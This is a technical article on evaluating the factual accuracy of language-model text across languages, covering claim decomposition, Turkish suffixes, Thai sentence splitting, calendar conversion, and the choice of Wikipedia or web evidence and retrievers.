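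*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) shows how two systems split the same two sentences into different numbers of claims. The first sentence places France in Europe, and the second reads "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VERISCORE's extractor writes one claim per sentence. RefChecker, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, produces four because the year and the exclusion each get a separate claim. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50% with VERISCORE's claims and 75% with RefChecker's.

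### How the size of a claim moves the score

Suppose an extractor finds five claims in a biography of Marie Curie. Four are supported, and the fifth is "Marie Curie won the Fields Medal in Oslo in 1936." She never won that medal, so the score is 4/5, or 80%. Another extractor splits the false statement into three claims: she won the Fields Medal, she won it in Oslo, and she won it in 1936. All three are false, and the score drops to 4/7, or 57%.

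Splitting can also raise the score. If the fifth claim is "Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in Stockholm in 1912", only the year is wrong (it was 1911). Splitting it in the same way gives two supported claims and one unsupported claim, so the score goes from 4/5 (80%) to 6/7 (86%).

More generally, take a response with $n$ claims and a score of $f$. If an extractor splits one unsupported claim into $k$ pieces, of which the evidence supports $t$, the new score is

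$$f' = \frac{nf + t}{n + k - 1}$$

This is higher than $f$ only if $t/(k-1) > f$. Fine splitting therefore penalizes a model more when it invents a whole event and less when it gets one detail of a real event wrong.

Over many biographies, these effects can cancel out. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied seven decomposition methods to the same English biographies, which twelve models had written about 500 people. The coarsest method found 20.2 claims per biography and the finest 43.5, yet both gave an average FActScore of 33.0%. The other prompt-based methods gave between 33.8% and 35.3%. Only a method based on a grammatical parser scored far lower, at 24.1%, and it produced claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

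Comparisons between models were less stable. With the coarsest method, ChatGPT scored 8.6 points higher than Alpaca 65B, an early open model, but with the finest it scored only 4.2 points higher. The length penalty probably caused part of the change, since the coarsest method found only about 11 claims in an average Alpaca biography.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the choice between large and small claims. Their system keeps the core statement and its qualifiers together when it looks for evidence, but scores each part separately. The French population sentence then has three scored parts (the population, the year and the exclusion), so a wrong year makes only one of the three wrong. They tested the system on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had labelled. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they used, its scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared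 with 9.0 for VERISCORE and 8.5 for RefChecker. The human scores count small, FActScore-style claims, which favours methods that count small units.

### A Turkish sentence, suffix by suffix

In English, separate words such as "who", "in", "by" and "into" often show where one piece of information joins another. Turkish is an agglutinative language, one that builds long words from chains of suffixes, and it puts much of this information inside the words. Take this sentence:

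*Ankara'da doğan ve 1990'da emekli olan yazarın üç kitabı Almancaya çevrilmiş.*

A close translation is "Three books by the writer, who was born in Ankara and retired in 1990, have reportedly been translated into German." The Turkish sentence has 11 words, and the English has 20.

| Information | Where it sits in the Turkish | Where it sits in the English |
|---|---|---|
| The writer was born in Ankara. | The participle *doğan* ("born") and the ending *-da* ("in") | "who was born in Ankara" |
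| The writer retired in 1990. | The participle *olan*, which goes with *emekli* ("retired"), and the ending *-da* | "and retired in 1990" |
| The books are the writer's. | The endings *-ın* on "writer" and *-ı* on "book" | "books by the writer" |
| Three books have been translated into German. | The main verb *çevrilmiş*, with the passive suffix *-il*, and *-ya* ("into") on "German" | "have been translated into German" |
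| The information is second-hand or inferred. | The ending *-miş* on the main verb | "reportedly", or nothing |

*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) identifies the same passive suffix in *getirildi*, "was brought", and also explains the last row of the table. In the traditional account, *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means that Ahmet saw Ali and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali, and that the speaker heard this from someone or worked it out. Linguists write the two endings as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the letters that change to match the rest of the word.

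A native-language extractor can't copy the first two claims directly from the sentence. *Doğan* is a participle, so to write "The writer was born in Ankara" as a full Turkish sentence, the extractor has to replace it with a complete verb. It must choose between *doğdu*, which states the birth as plain fact, and *doğmuş*, which marks it as hearsay, which the original didn't do. The English translation already contains "was born", so an English extractor doesn't have to choose.

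The translator also has to choose between readings. *Yazarın üç kitabı* can be translated as "three books by the writer" or "the writer's three books". The second suggests that the writer has published only three, which an extractor could turn into a separate claim. If the translator drops "reportedly", the English doesn't show that the original statement was hedged.

Suppose the writer really retired in 1991 and everything else is right. An extractor that writes one claim per verb produces three claims, two of them supported, for a score of 67%. If it adds a separate claim that the writer retired, the score is 75%. If it also adds a claim that someone reported the translations, which an encyclopedia is unlikely to confirm, the score falls to 60%.

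### Whether hearsay belongs to the claim

An evaluator can't treat *-mIş* as a fixed label for "I was told this", because Karakaş and Şimşek's experiment shows that speakers use it more flexibly. They asked 75 native speakers to supply the missing last word of sentences that each named an outside source. Some sources were trustworthy, such as a text message from the town council about the water supply, and others less so, such as the lady next door. Among answers with one of the two endings, *-DI* made up 68% for trusted sources and 52% for the others. Speakers used the supposedly first-hand ending for second-hand information more often than not, and used *-mIş* more when they had less reason to believe the source.

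The ending thus indicates how far the writer vouches for a statement, much as "apparently" does in English. Song and colleagues would count it as part of the claim, because they define a claim as a predicate (usually a verb) together with its arguments, its modifiers and any hedge. FActScore's definition doesn't settle whether it belongs there. A reasonable compromise is to leave *-miş* in the claim, where a Turkish reader can see it, and to have the verifier judge only whether the three books have been translated. Making the hedge a second claim would lower a model's score for being cautious.

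The problem may be rare in encyclopedic answers, because formal Turkish often uses *çevrilmiştir*, where the extra *-tir* presents the event as established fact. The problem is more likely in a chatbot's conversational answers.

Models also seem to favor the plain ending. Karakaş and Şimşek gave similar sentences to ten models, most of them small. Gemma 3 27B, whose choices varied most consistently with how trustworthy the source was, still chose *-DI* in 98% of its usable answers for trusted sources and 89% for the others. An extractor with the same bias might rewrite *çevrilmiş* as *çevrildi* and remove the hedge without any translation. This experiment tested sentence completion, so it doesn't show how often extractors do that. None of the studies that checked extracted claims for errors used Turkish. The nearest evidence is from Azerbaijani, a closely related agglutinative language. Song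 and colleagues found that extraction into English was about as accurate for Azerbaijani as for the other languages.

### Finding the end of a sentence

FActScore's extractor receives one sentence at a time, so the response has to be split into sentences first. In English, a full stop followed by a space and a capital letter usually marks the end of a sentence. Thai has no capital letters, doesn't put spaces between words, and usually has no full stop at the end of a sentence. Writers put spaces between some phrases and some sentences, so a space may not mark a sentence boundary.

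*scb-mt-en-th-2020* (2020), a large collection of paired English and Thai texts, used a standard tool to split the English into sentences. Splitting the Thai required training a model to predict sentence boundaries from the surrounding words, and the paper separately measured how well the model identified which spaces ended a sentence.

Thai abbreviations can contain full stops, which can mislead a sentence splitter designed for English. The guidelines for *khammoon* (2026), a tool that divides Thai text into its smallest meaningful parts, cover the abbreviation พ.ศ., which comes before years in the Buddhist calendar. A simple splitter could treat the second full stop in "พ.ศ. 2569" as the end of a sentence and separate the year from the words it belongs to.

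Even word boundaries depend on context. The guidelines in *khammoon* include the string รอบอก, which means "around the chest" in a sentence about measuring someone for a shirt and "wait to tell" in another. The string ทำลาย can mean "destroy" or "make a pattern", so an extractor that divides it wrongly could turn a sentence about paper decorations into a claim about destruction. Strong language models usually infer the right meaning from context, but a program that splits the text before it reaches the model may not.

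Chinese is easier to split because it has its own full stop, 。, although no space follows it. A splitter that looks only for the Latin full stop would pass a whole paragraph to the extractor as one sentence, but adding 。 to its rules fixes that. Chinese writers also often use commas to join statements that an English writer would put in separate sentences, so a Chinese sentence may still hold more information than an English one.

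An evaluator can also give the extractor longer passages. Liu and colleagues' system can split a document into chunks of adjustable size and give the extractor the previous chunk as context. The extractor then depends less on exact sentence boundaries, though a program still has to determine where to cut a long document.

### Names, acronyms and romanised text

A name can look different in each script. In Bengali, Rabindranath Tagore's surname is ঠাকুর, which corresponds letter by letter to "Thakur". If a translator writes "Rabindranath Thakur", the retriever and verifier have to match that name to an English article about Tagore. Some responses give a name in two scripts, as in "Dostoevsky (Достоевский)". One extractor may ignore the brackets, while another writes a separate claim that the Russian spelling of the name is Достоевский. That claim is true and easy to get right, so it raises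 the score of any response that contains an error.

Mixed scripts can cause worse misunderstandings. In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) had models judge 5,006 claims about Indian news in both languages. One Telugu claim was that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had inaugurated 44 strategic bridges built by BRO. The acronym, written in Latin letters, stands for the Border Roads Organisation, but a model misread it as "brother" and answered that the minister himself, not his brother, had inaugurated the bridges.

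The model made this mistake while judging a complete claim, not while splitting a text into claims. The same misreading during decomposition could produce the claim that Singh's brother built 44 bridges. The Telugu sentence had been machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers, so a model can still misread a well-checked translation.

Chikkala and colleagues had another model sort the wrong Telugu verdicts by type of error. The model identified translation errors in 8.6% of the claims with one method of retrieving evidence, and in 0.3% with another that used text from web pages already known to be relevant. These rates cover all types of translation error, so they don't show how often acronyms alone cause trouble. An evaluator can reduce the risk by spelling out acronyms when decontextualising claims, provided the extractor can expand them correctly.

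The models' explanations in Telugu sometimes mixed in English ("Tenglish"). Many people also type languages such as Hindi and Telugu entirely in Latin letters, and a chatbot may answer in the same way. Spelling then varies between writers, and an extractor may treat two spellings of a name as two people. Converting the text back to its usual script before decomposition would make it easier to match with native-language evidence, but names can also change during the conversion.

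### Large numbers and calendars

Numbers need conversion too. Indian languages count in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million), while Chinese, Japanese and Korean group large numbers by ten thousands. In Japanese, 120 million is 1億2000万, literally "one hundred-million and two thousand ten-thousands", which should go into one claim because it is one number. A translator who mistakes 億 for "billion" multiplies the first part by ten and makes a correct population figure false.

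Years can differ just as much between calendars. The Thai year 2569 is 2026, and the Japanese year Shōwa 27 is 1952. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) tested models on Japanese era names, which change when a new emperor takes the throne. Leading models and models built for Japanese were fairly good at simple conversions, but they had difficulty reasoning across a change of era and recalling people's birth years in the Japanese calendar, both of which a biography can require.

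*SPAN* (2025) tested date conversions between the Gregorian calendar and five others (Chinese lunar, Shaka, Hebrew, Islamic and Persian) and found that models were more accurate converting from Gregorian dates than to them. A translate-first pipeline converts in the less accurate direction, turning local dates into Gregorian ones for an English verifier. A native-language pipeline avoids this conversion if its evidence uses the same calendar as the response.

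Some date conversions have no single right answer. The Persian year 1331 ran from March 1952 to March 1953. If a response gives only "born in 1331", a translator who writes "born in 1952" has added information, and the translated claim may be false even though the original was true. "Born in 1952 or 1953" would be a faithful translation. For full dates, having a program do the arithmetic is safer, and *SPAN* includes an agent that writes code to do this.

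Writers may give a year in both the Japanese and Western calendars if they expect readers to need both, as in 昭和27年（1952年）, "Shōwa 27 (1952)". An extractor that writes a separate birth-year claim for each version counts the same fact twice. But if the two years disagree because the model made a mistake, the evaluator needs both claims to detect it.

### Fixing the unit with examples

The simplest way to control the size of a claim is to give the extractor examples of the claims the evaluator wants. Wanner and colleagues found that examples mattered more than instructions. Two methods with the same examples but different instructions found 32.6 and 32.9 claims per biography. When they kept the example sentences but rewrote the lists of claims by hand, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of the simplest possible statements, the extractor found 43.5. Using one fixed example instead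 of seven, alongside an example chosen to resemble each sentence, added only 1.3 claims.

This approach can be used in any language the extractor can read, provided someone writes suitable examples. English examples can't show what to do with a Turkish participle or *-miş*, and examples translated from English may contain few such features. A Turkish set should include sentences like the one about the writer, with the evaluator's decisions written out. Wanner and colleagues tested only English and say they don't know whether their results hold in other languages. Vu and colleagues' pilot suggests that good examples may not be enough, since GPT-4 split the same sentence into different numbers of claims in English, Spanish and Arabic.

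*The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares a fixed six-part frame (who, what, when, where, why and how) with a list of atomic facts. The frame would have the same slots in every language, but it breaks short claims into pieces too vague to check. The list avoids this because its length depends on the claim's content.

### Counting verbs instead of words

The Turkish sentence and its English translation each have three predicates (being born, retiring and being translated), so an extractor that follows Song and colleagues' definition should write three claims in either language, however many words or suffixes express them. "In 1990" stays in the retirement claim as a modifier. The definition is less clear about the writer's ownership of the books, which neither language expresses with a verb.

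There is some evidence that people can apply this definition across languages. Counting partial matches, Song and colleagues found more than 91% agreement between their annotators' lists of claims in every language, including Azerbaijani. But the annotators started from a model's English drafts, so the agreement doesn't show whether people would divide the sentences the same way if they worked from scratch or wrote in Azerbaijani.

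*Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) labels each predicate with questions and answers, such as "Where was someone born?" and "Ankara", and transfers these labels to Hebrew, Russian and French. Hebrew builds words around consonant roots and Russian has many case endings, so the method isn't limited to languages that resemble English. But none of the three is agglutinative, and the method labels relations in a sentence without scoring whether they are true.

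Automatic grammar tools can also introduce errors. In Wanner and colleagues' English experiment, the original sentence supported only 86% of the claims from the parser-based method, compared with 94% to 98% for the other methods. That parser-based method produced the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about a mathematician's two degrees. Such tools are usually less accurate in languages with less labelled text, so a definition based on predicates is safer as guidance for a language model than as a fixed program.

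### Keeping the sentence whole

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting most sentences. The system builds a graph of the people, places or things that a sentence explicitly connects in pairs. If all the pairs connect and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks the pairs separately and looks for more evidence about any that remain uncertain.

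For the Turkish sentence, the pairs might be (writer, Ankara), (writer, 1990), (writer, three books) and (three books, German). The longest path, from Ankara to German, has three links, so the whole sentence would get a single verdict and fail if the retirement year is wrong. This loses the partial credit that researchers introduced atomic claims to provide.

In return, the verifier always gets the full sentence, which includes the negation, hedges and attribution that the graph leaves out. A verifier that reads Turkish would therefore still have *-miş*. The extractor also never has to turn a participle into a full verb.

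The benefit was measured in English. On 2,468 sentences that three systems had all covered, ElementCheck was 57% accurate at distinguishing supported, refuted and uncertain sentences, compared with 52% for VERISCORE. These figures give each type of verdict equal weight. When the only categories were supported and not supported, both were about 74% accurate.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the links are as easy to find when suffixes express them. Two other language models judged 87% to 90% of the pairs correct in English, and the main error was linking things that merely appeared in the same sentence. Sentence boundaries also matter more in this approach than in FActScore. A long Chinese sentence gets one verdict, but the same content gets three if an English writer divides it into three sentences.

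### Splitting by a fixed rule

A program can also cut the text at predictable points. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) starts a new piece at each punctuation mark or common function word, such as "in" or "and", though several in a row start only one new piece. The program gives the same result every time, and it processed the entire dataset in six seconds, compared with the 2,758 seconds the models took to write the answers.

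The dataset contains short answers in English, French, Spanish and German. Dentan and colleagues chose these languages because their function words and punctuation work in similar ways. They expect the program to adapt easily to other similar languages but haven't tested it on any. They write that adding Chinese, Arabic or Russian would make the program more complex.

The Turkish sentence shows why. Applied to the English translation, the rule makes nine pieces, not counting the final full stop:

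- Three books
- by the writer
- , who was born
- in Ankara
- and retired
- in 1990
- , have reportedly
- been translated
- into German

In the Turkish, the only separate function word is *ve* ("and"), because suffixes express "by", "in" and "into". The same rule therefore produces two pieces, *Ankara'da doğan* ("born in Ankara") and everything else. If the retirement year is wrong, the English could score 8/9 and the Turkish 1/2. In Thai and Chinese, the program would need to identify the words before it could look for function words.

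Pieces such as "in 1990" also make no sense on their own. Dentan and colleagues built the program to measure how uncertain a model is about each part of its answer, so the pieces can stay in their original context. A FActScore-style verifier would need that context added back. Even with a fixed rule, some pieces are hard to judge. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed about at least one piece in nearly a quarter of the answers, and Dentan and colleagues left those answers out of the final dataset.

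## The language of the evidence

A true claim can fail verification even after perfect extraction if the article used to check it is too short to mention it. Translate-first pipelines usually rely on English Wikipedia and native-language pipelines on the local edition, so an evaluator who switches pipelines tends to switch evidence too. Chataigner and colleagues' two set-ups differed in this way, so a gap between their scores could come from the translation, the articles or both.

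The choice of evidence alone can have a large effect on how many claims are judged to be supported. Vu and colleagues had native speakers label the claims in 32 biographies per language, once using a single Wikipedia page in that language and once using the whole internet. The table shows the percentage of claims they marked as supported.

| Biographies | One Wikipedia page | Whole internet | Difference |
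|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, by Gemini | 75.3 | 82.9 | 7.6 |
| Spanish, by GPT-4 | 88.4 | 97.3 | 8.9 |
| Arabic, by Gemini | 60.9 | 69.2 | 8.3 |
| Arabic, by GPT-4 | 81.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 |
| Bengali, by Gemini | 57.8 | 82.0 | 24.2 |
| Bengali, by GPT-4 | 61.2 | 97.5 | 36.3 |

People did all the labelling, so the differences can't have come from a translator or a verifier model. In Bengali, the choice of evidence changed the score by 24 points for one model and 36 for the other, compared with about four points for round-trip translation.

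The ranking of the languages also changes with the evidence. Bengali comes last for both models when the evidence is one page. With the whole internet as evidence, GPT-4's Bengali biographies score highest of the three languages, and Gemini's score within a point of its Spanish ones.

Suppose a page supports a share $c$ of the claims that a wider source would support, and supports nothing else. If the wider source gives a score of $f$, the page gives

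$$f_{\text{page}} = c f$$

In the table, $c$ is about 0.91 for Spanish, 0.88 to 0.90 for Arabic, and only 0.63 to 0.70 for Bengali. A low $c$ narrows the gap between two models' scores, especially if the better model includes true details that the page leaves out. GPT-4's lead over Gemini in Bengali is 15.5 points with the internet as evidence and 3.4 with one page.

### Replacing the English article

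Shafayat and colleagues tested how well other language editions of Wikipedia can replace the English one as evidence. They used the English biographies that Min and colleagues had labelled, and had GPT-3.5 translate the articles about the same people from eight other editions into English. The pipeline then scored the same biographies against each edition's translated articles, so only the evidence changed.

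The error was close to zero with the original English article, somewhat higher with French, Spanish and German ones, and higher again with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It grew roughly linearly as the articles got shorter. Shafayat and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked longer articles, using 100 people per language who had both an English article and a substantial one in the other language.

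Combining Wikipedia editions reduced the error. The three Asian-language editions (Chinese, Korean and Bengali) together still had an error of about 0.2, which was lower than for any one of them and close to that of a single European edition. Combining the European editions, or all eight non-English editions, brought the error near zero. Combining can't help someone who has just one short article in one language.

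These errors are relative to English Wikipedia, because Min and colleagues' annotators used it to label the claims. If the Korean article supported a true claim that the English one omitted, the experiment would count that as an error. The results therefore show when other editions can replace a good English article. They are less informative about a provincial politician who has no English article, where an evaluator most needs an alternative.

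### Local people and local editions

Vu and colleagues chose their 32 subjects to cover that case. They included local and international figures, and divided them into popular and less popular ones by page views. "Local" meant from the wider region where people speak the language, such as the Arab world. They then compared labels based on each language's Wikipedia with labels based on the whole internet.

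Spanish Wikipedia was more accurate than English Wikipedia for popular local figures, while English was more accurate for less popular international ones. Arabic Wikipedia was also more accurate than English for popular local figures, but English was more accurate for both groups of international figures. English Wikipedia was more accurate than Bengali Wikipedia in all four categories, including local figures. Each category had only about eight people, so one unusually good or bad article could change a comparison, but the Bengali result is at least consistent across categories.

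English Wikipedia was still less accurate for local Bengali figures than for international ones. An evaluator who switches from Bengali to English evidence therefore gains coverage overall but judges a biography of a Bengali novelist more harshly than one of a Hollywood actor.

Checking claims against more of the local Wikipedia edition doesn't solve the problem. In the main set of biographies, letting annotators use all of Bengali Wikipedia instead of one page raised Gemini's score only from 58.8% to 60.6%, and GPT-4's from 72.0% to 74.5%. Most of the information missing from the single page was missing from the rest of the edition too.

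For some subjects, suitable text in the local language may not exist in a convenient form. *AfrIFact* covers health claims in ten African languages, but its team lacked structured health documents written in those languages, so they used human translations of 93 articles from the World Health Organization's website. For culture and news, they could collect Wikipedia and news articles written in each language.

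### Searching the web

If the local Wikipedia has too little information, the evaluator can search the web. Vu and colleagues tried this with Gemini as the verifier. They also tried two other remedies: giving Gemini more passages from the Wikipedia page, and adding background text that GPT-4 wrote from memory. The table gives percentage accuracy on biographies that Gemini wrote, measured against the internet-based human labels. I added a row for a verifier that accepts every claim.

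| Evidence | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages from the local page | 74.3 | 77.9 | 60.6 |
| 20 passages from the local page | 77.3 | 79.9 | 69.1 |
| Local page and GPT-4's background text | 84.6 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| Google search | 83.2 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| People reading the local page | 91.9 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| Accepting every claim | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

Bengali gained the most from web search, rising from 60.6% to 86.8%. An automatic verifier with Google was more accurate in Bengali than native speakers who had only the Wikipedia page.

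The last row makes the gain look smaller. Most of the claims were true, so a verifier that approved everything would have been right 82% of the time in Bengali, and in Spanish it would have nearly matched web search. With web search, the verifier wrongly rejected fewer supported claims, and in Bengali the share fell from 47% to 12%. But it also wrongly accepted more unsupported claims, with the share rising from 3% to 19% in Bengali, from 15% to 37% in Arabic, and from 18% to 45% in Spanish. An evaluator who mainly wants to catch false claims might prefer the Wikipedia page in Spanish and the web in Bengali.

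GPT-4's background text has a more basic problem when GPT-4 also wrote the biography, because it can put the same false date in both the biography and the evidence. With this text added, the verifier accepted about four in five of the unsupported claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies, though fewer than 3% of the claims were unsupported.

How much of each web page the verifier reads also matters. In *SEEK*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared search snippets with passages from full web pages, using claims in 25 languages. They trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models to assign one of seven verdicts. On the main test, Llama's score (out of 1) rose from 0.40 with snippets to 0.65 with ordinary passages and 0.67 with passages split where the topic changed. On the hardest test, which required the models to generalise furthest from their training data, Llama scored 0.22 with both snippets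 and ordinary passages, and 0.30 with passages split by topic.

These pages included fact-checking articles, which often state a verdict on the claim being checked. Part of the improvement may come from the model reading that verdict. Fact-checking articles seldom cover the claims in a biography that a chatbot has just written, so full pages may help less with those claims.

### Finding the passage

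Evidence can exist but not reach the verifier. Vu and colleagues examined 180 claims on which Gemini and the annotators disagreed. In 33 cases, the retriever had missed the right passage. In another 32, the information was in a table that the software had lost when it converted the article to plain text. One such table listed the tennis player Margaret Court's titles, and without it the verifier rejected a true claim about her first major tournament.

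They also compared retrievers on claims and Wikipedia articles that Google Translate had translated from English. Two of the retrievers, Distill and Paraphrase, are multilingual embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's. The third, BM25, is an older keyword method that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. The table shows recall with five passages, in percent.

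| Retriever | English | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill | 67.7 | 64.7 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 51.2 |
| Paraphrase | 65.8 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 54.7 |
| BM25 | 67.0 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 64.7 | 61.8 |

Distill was slightly better than BM25 keyword search in English and more than ten points worse in Bengali. An embedding model has to learn what Bengali words mean from limited training text, while BM25 only has to match words in the query to the same words in the document. In Chinese, BM25 came last of the three methods, perhaps because it depends on splitting the text into words correctly.

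The test may overstate how well BM25 performs. Google Translate produced both the claims and the articles, so a name probably had the same spelling in each. A model writing in Bengali may spell a foreign name differently from a Wikipedia editor.

In *AfrIFact*, keyword search also did well on text that people had written in the language. Retrievers ranked the sentences of one document by how well they supported or refuted a claim, and each ranking received a score from 0 to 1. On culture and news, the keyword method BM25 averaged 0.54 across the African languages, and the best embedding model, which was built for African languages, averaged 0.52. On the translated health documents, that embedding model scored 0.41 and BM25 scored 0.38. Making a general embedding model more than ten times larger added only 0.02 or 0.03.

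Better retrieval helps only if the verifier uses the retrieved evidence. Most of the models in *AfrIFact* gained little or nothing when the prompt pointed out the relevant sentences in the document. The team suspects that these models relied on their own knowledge. Since the models had the full document either way, some may also have found the sentences without help. After one 14-billion-parameter model had extra training on the task, pointing out the sentences raised its average accuracy from 47% to 60% on health claims but left it at about 50% on culture and news claims.

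An evaluator who checks claims against a single article can now often skip retrieval. The Wikipedia pages in Vu and colleagues' study averaged 13 to 16 passages, so their 20-passage setting usually gave the verifier the entire text. That alone raised accuracy in Bengali by 8.5 points, and current models can read much longer articles. Retrieval is still needed to search a whole Wikipedia or the web.

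### Translating before or after the search

Since retrievers work better in English, some of the benefit that people attribute to translation may come from retrieval. Vu and colleagues separated the two by changing the order of the steps. In one version, they translated the claims and the local Wikipedia page into English and then searched for passages. In the other, they searched in the original language and then translated what they found. Both versions used the same local page, so neither had the wider coverage of English Wikipedia.

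Gemini was again the verifier. This time it was scored against human labels based on one Wikipedia page, so these accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which were based on the internet.

| Biographies | No translation | Translated before the search | Translated after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, by Gemini | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Spanish, by GPT-4 | 73.9 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
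| Arabic, by Gemini | 80.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Arabic, by GPT-4 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 77.5 |
| Bengali, by Gemini | 71.9 | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Bengali, by GPT-4 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 65.0 |

For Gemini's Bengali biographies, translating into English before the search raised accuracy by almost eight points, while translating after it lowered accuracy slightly. This fits the idea that the gain came from searching in English. But for GPT-4's biographies, translating before the search made almost no difference, and translating after it lowered accuracy by more than five points.

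For Bengali, searching in English beat searching in Bengali by nine and five points on the two sets of translated text. But translation also had a drawback, which cancelled the benefit for GPT-4's biographies. Vu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or less in Spanish and Arabic mean little.

For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, translating before the search raised the automatic score from 53.0% to 62.1%, close to the 61.2% that people gave with the same page. Accuracy on individual claims didn't improve, because the verifier wrongly rejected fewer claims but wrongly approved more. These errors offset each other in the total score.

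### Searching several languages at once

Modern retrievers strongly favour some languages, even though they can search documents in many languages together, which in principle removes the need to pick an edition. In an *AfrIFact* test where every health document was available in all 11 languages, embedding models scored roughly 50% to 70% lower when they had to find the relevant documents in every language than when they had to find only those in the claim's language.

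In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied the next step, in which a second model, called a reranker, chooses the best few passages from a longer list. Their systems answered questions in 13 languages, and for each question the reranker kept five of 50 candidate passages. Well over half of the passages it kept were in English or the language of the question. For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, the top five passages were in the question's language but uninformative, and the passage with the answer, in another language, ranked tenth.

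To estimate how much the reranker's choices lowered scores, Wang and colleagues had the model answer once from each language's passages and kept the best answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score from 48.9 to 63.6. That is an upper limit, because they chose the best answer by comparing each one with the correct answer, and a model with several attempts will sometimes be right by chance. Still, the gain suggests that the reranker often left out useful evidence that was in the candidate list.

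A preference for English may be reasonable if the answers are in English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 73% of the correct passages in a common benchmark were in English Wikipedia, compared with 0.8% in Korean. As that imbalance would suggest, translating Korean questions into English raised the share of correct passages found from 16% to 25%. The researchers then estimated how much of each retriever's language preference came from factors such as the amount of text in each language and the location of the answers.

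After this correction, the preference for English shrank, and Park and colleagues conclude that retrievers mainly favour documents in the language of the question. Their figures support this conclusion less well than they support the drop in the preference for English. Documents in the question's language ranked first for four of the eight languages, up from three before the correction. The retrievers still slightly favoured English documents for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and narrowly favoured Japanese documents for Korean ones.

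A verifier may also handle passages in different languages unequally once it has them. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models only relevant documents and found that they cited the English ones more accurately. Accuracy was about 8% lower for Spanish documents and 9% lower for French, and the gap was wider for languages with less training text. However, *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that models answered non-English questions better from a passage in the same language than from an English passage with the same meaning. A Bengali claim may therefore be easier to check against a Bengali passage, if a good one exists.

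Apart from *AfrIFact*, which starts from claims, these studies concern answering questions. Like *AfrIFact*, *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) studies retrieval for fact-checking. The task is to match a social media post with an existing fact-check. The paper uses "retrieval bias" to mean a retriever's tendency to return certain items too often, whatever the post is about, which is different from favouring a language.

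The better of the two retrievers ranked a correct fact-check first for only 39% of posts, but it placed a correct one in the top 20 for 89%. COVID-19 was the subject of 23% of the posts but half of the retrieved fact-checks, which may be partly because the archive contains so many fact-checks about it. The most frequent result was a stray piece of web page code, which appeared in the top 20 for 159 posts.

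Vykopal and colleagues suggest that this tendency could do more harm in low-resource languages. In their data, the most common topic made up 21% of posts in low-resource languages and 12% in high-resource ones, so there is less variety to offset a retriever's bias toward certain results. They didn't test whether the lower variety causes more retrieval errors. Using Qwen3 8B to judge whether each candidate was relevant raised the overall share of posts with a correct first choice to 63%.

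A sensible precaution in claim checking is to search separately in English and the original language and keep some passages from each. The verifier then gets evidence in both languages, even if a joint ranking would have selected passages in only one.

### When two editions disagree

More evidence also brings more contradictions. FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, which is roughly true of one article but a less safe assumption for several editions written by different people. Shafayat and colleagues tested combined Wikipedias but measured only the total error, so their results don't show how often the editions disagreed.

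Suppose the Korean Wikipedia article on a painter gives 1913 as the year of birth and the English one gives 1914. If a model writes 1913 in a Korean biography, a native-language pipeline that checks against Korean Wikipedia accepts the claim, and a translate-first pipeline that checks against English Wikipedia rejects it, even though both have worked correctly.

Now take a biography with 20 claims. Both editions support 14 of them and neither supports two. The Korean edition supports another three that the English one contradicts, and the English edition supports one that the Korean one contradicts. The score depends on the rule:

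| Rule | Claims that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English edition only | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Korean edition only | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Either edition is enough | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Both editions must agree | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Leave out disputed claims | 14 of 16 | 88% |

Accepting a claim that either edition supports works well when the other doesn't cover it, but where one edition gives 1913 and the other 1914, this rule would accept both years, even in the same response. Requiring both editions to support a claim would turn every gap in the smaller edition into a rejection, so a Bengali response would lose points for nearly everything that Bengali Wikipedia omits.

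A claim that an edition doesn't mention needs different treatment from one it contradicts, but FActScore labels both "not supported". *AfrIFact* uses three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. With these, an evaluator can check each claim against each edition separately. If one edition supports the claim and the other doesn't have enough information, the claim passes. If one supports it and the other refutes it, the evaluator adds it to a list of disputes.

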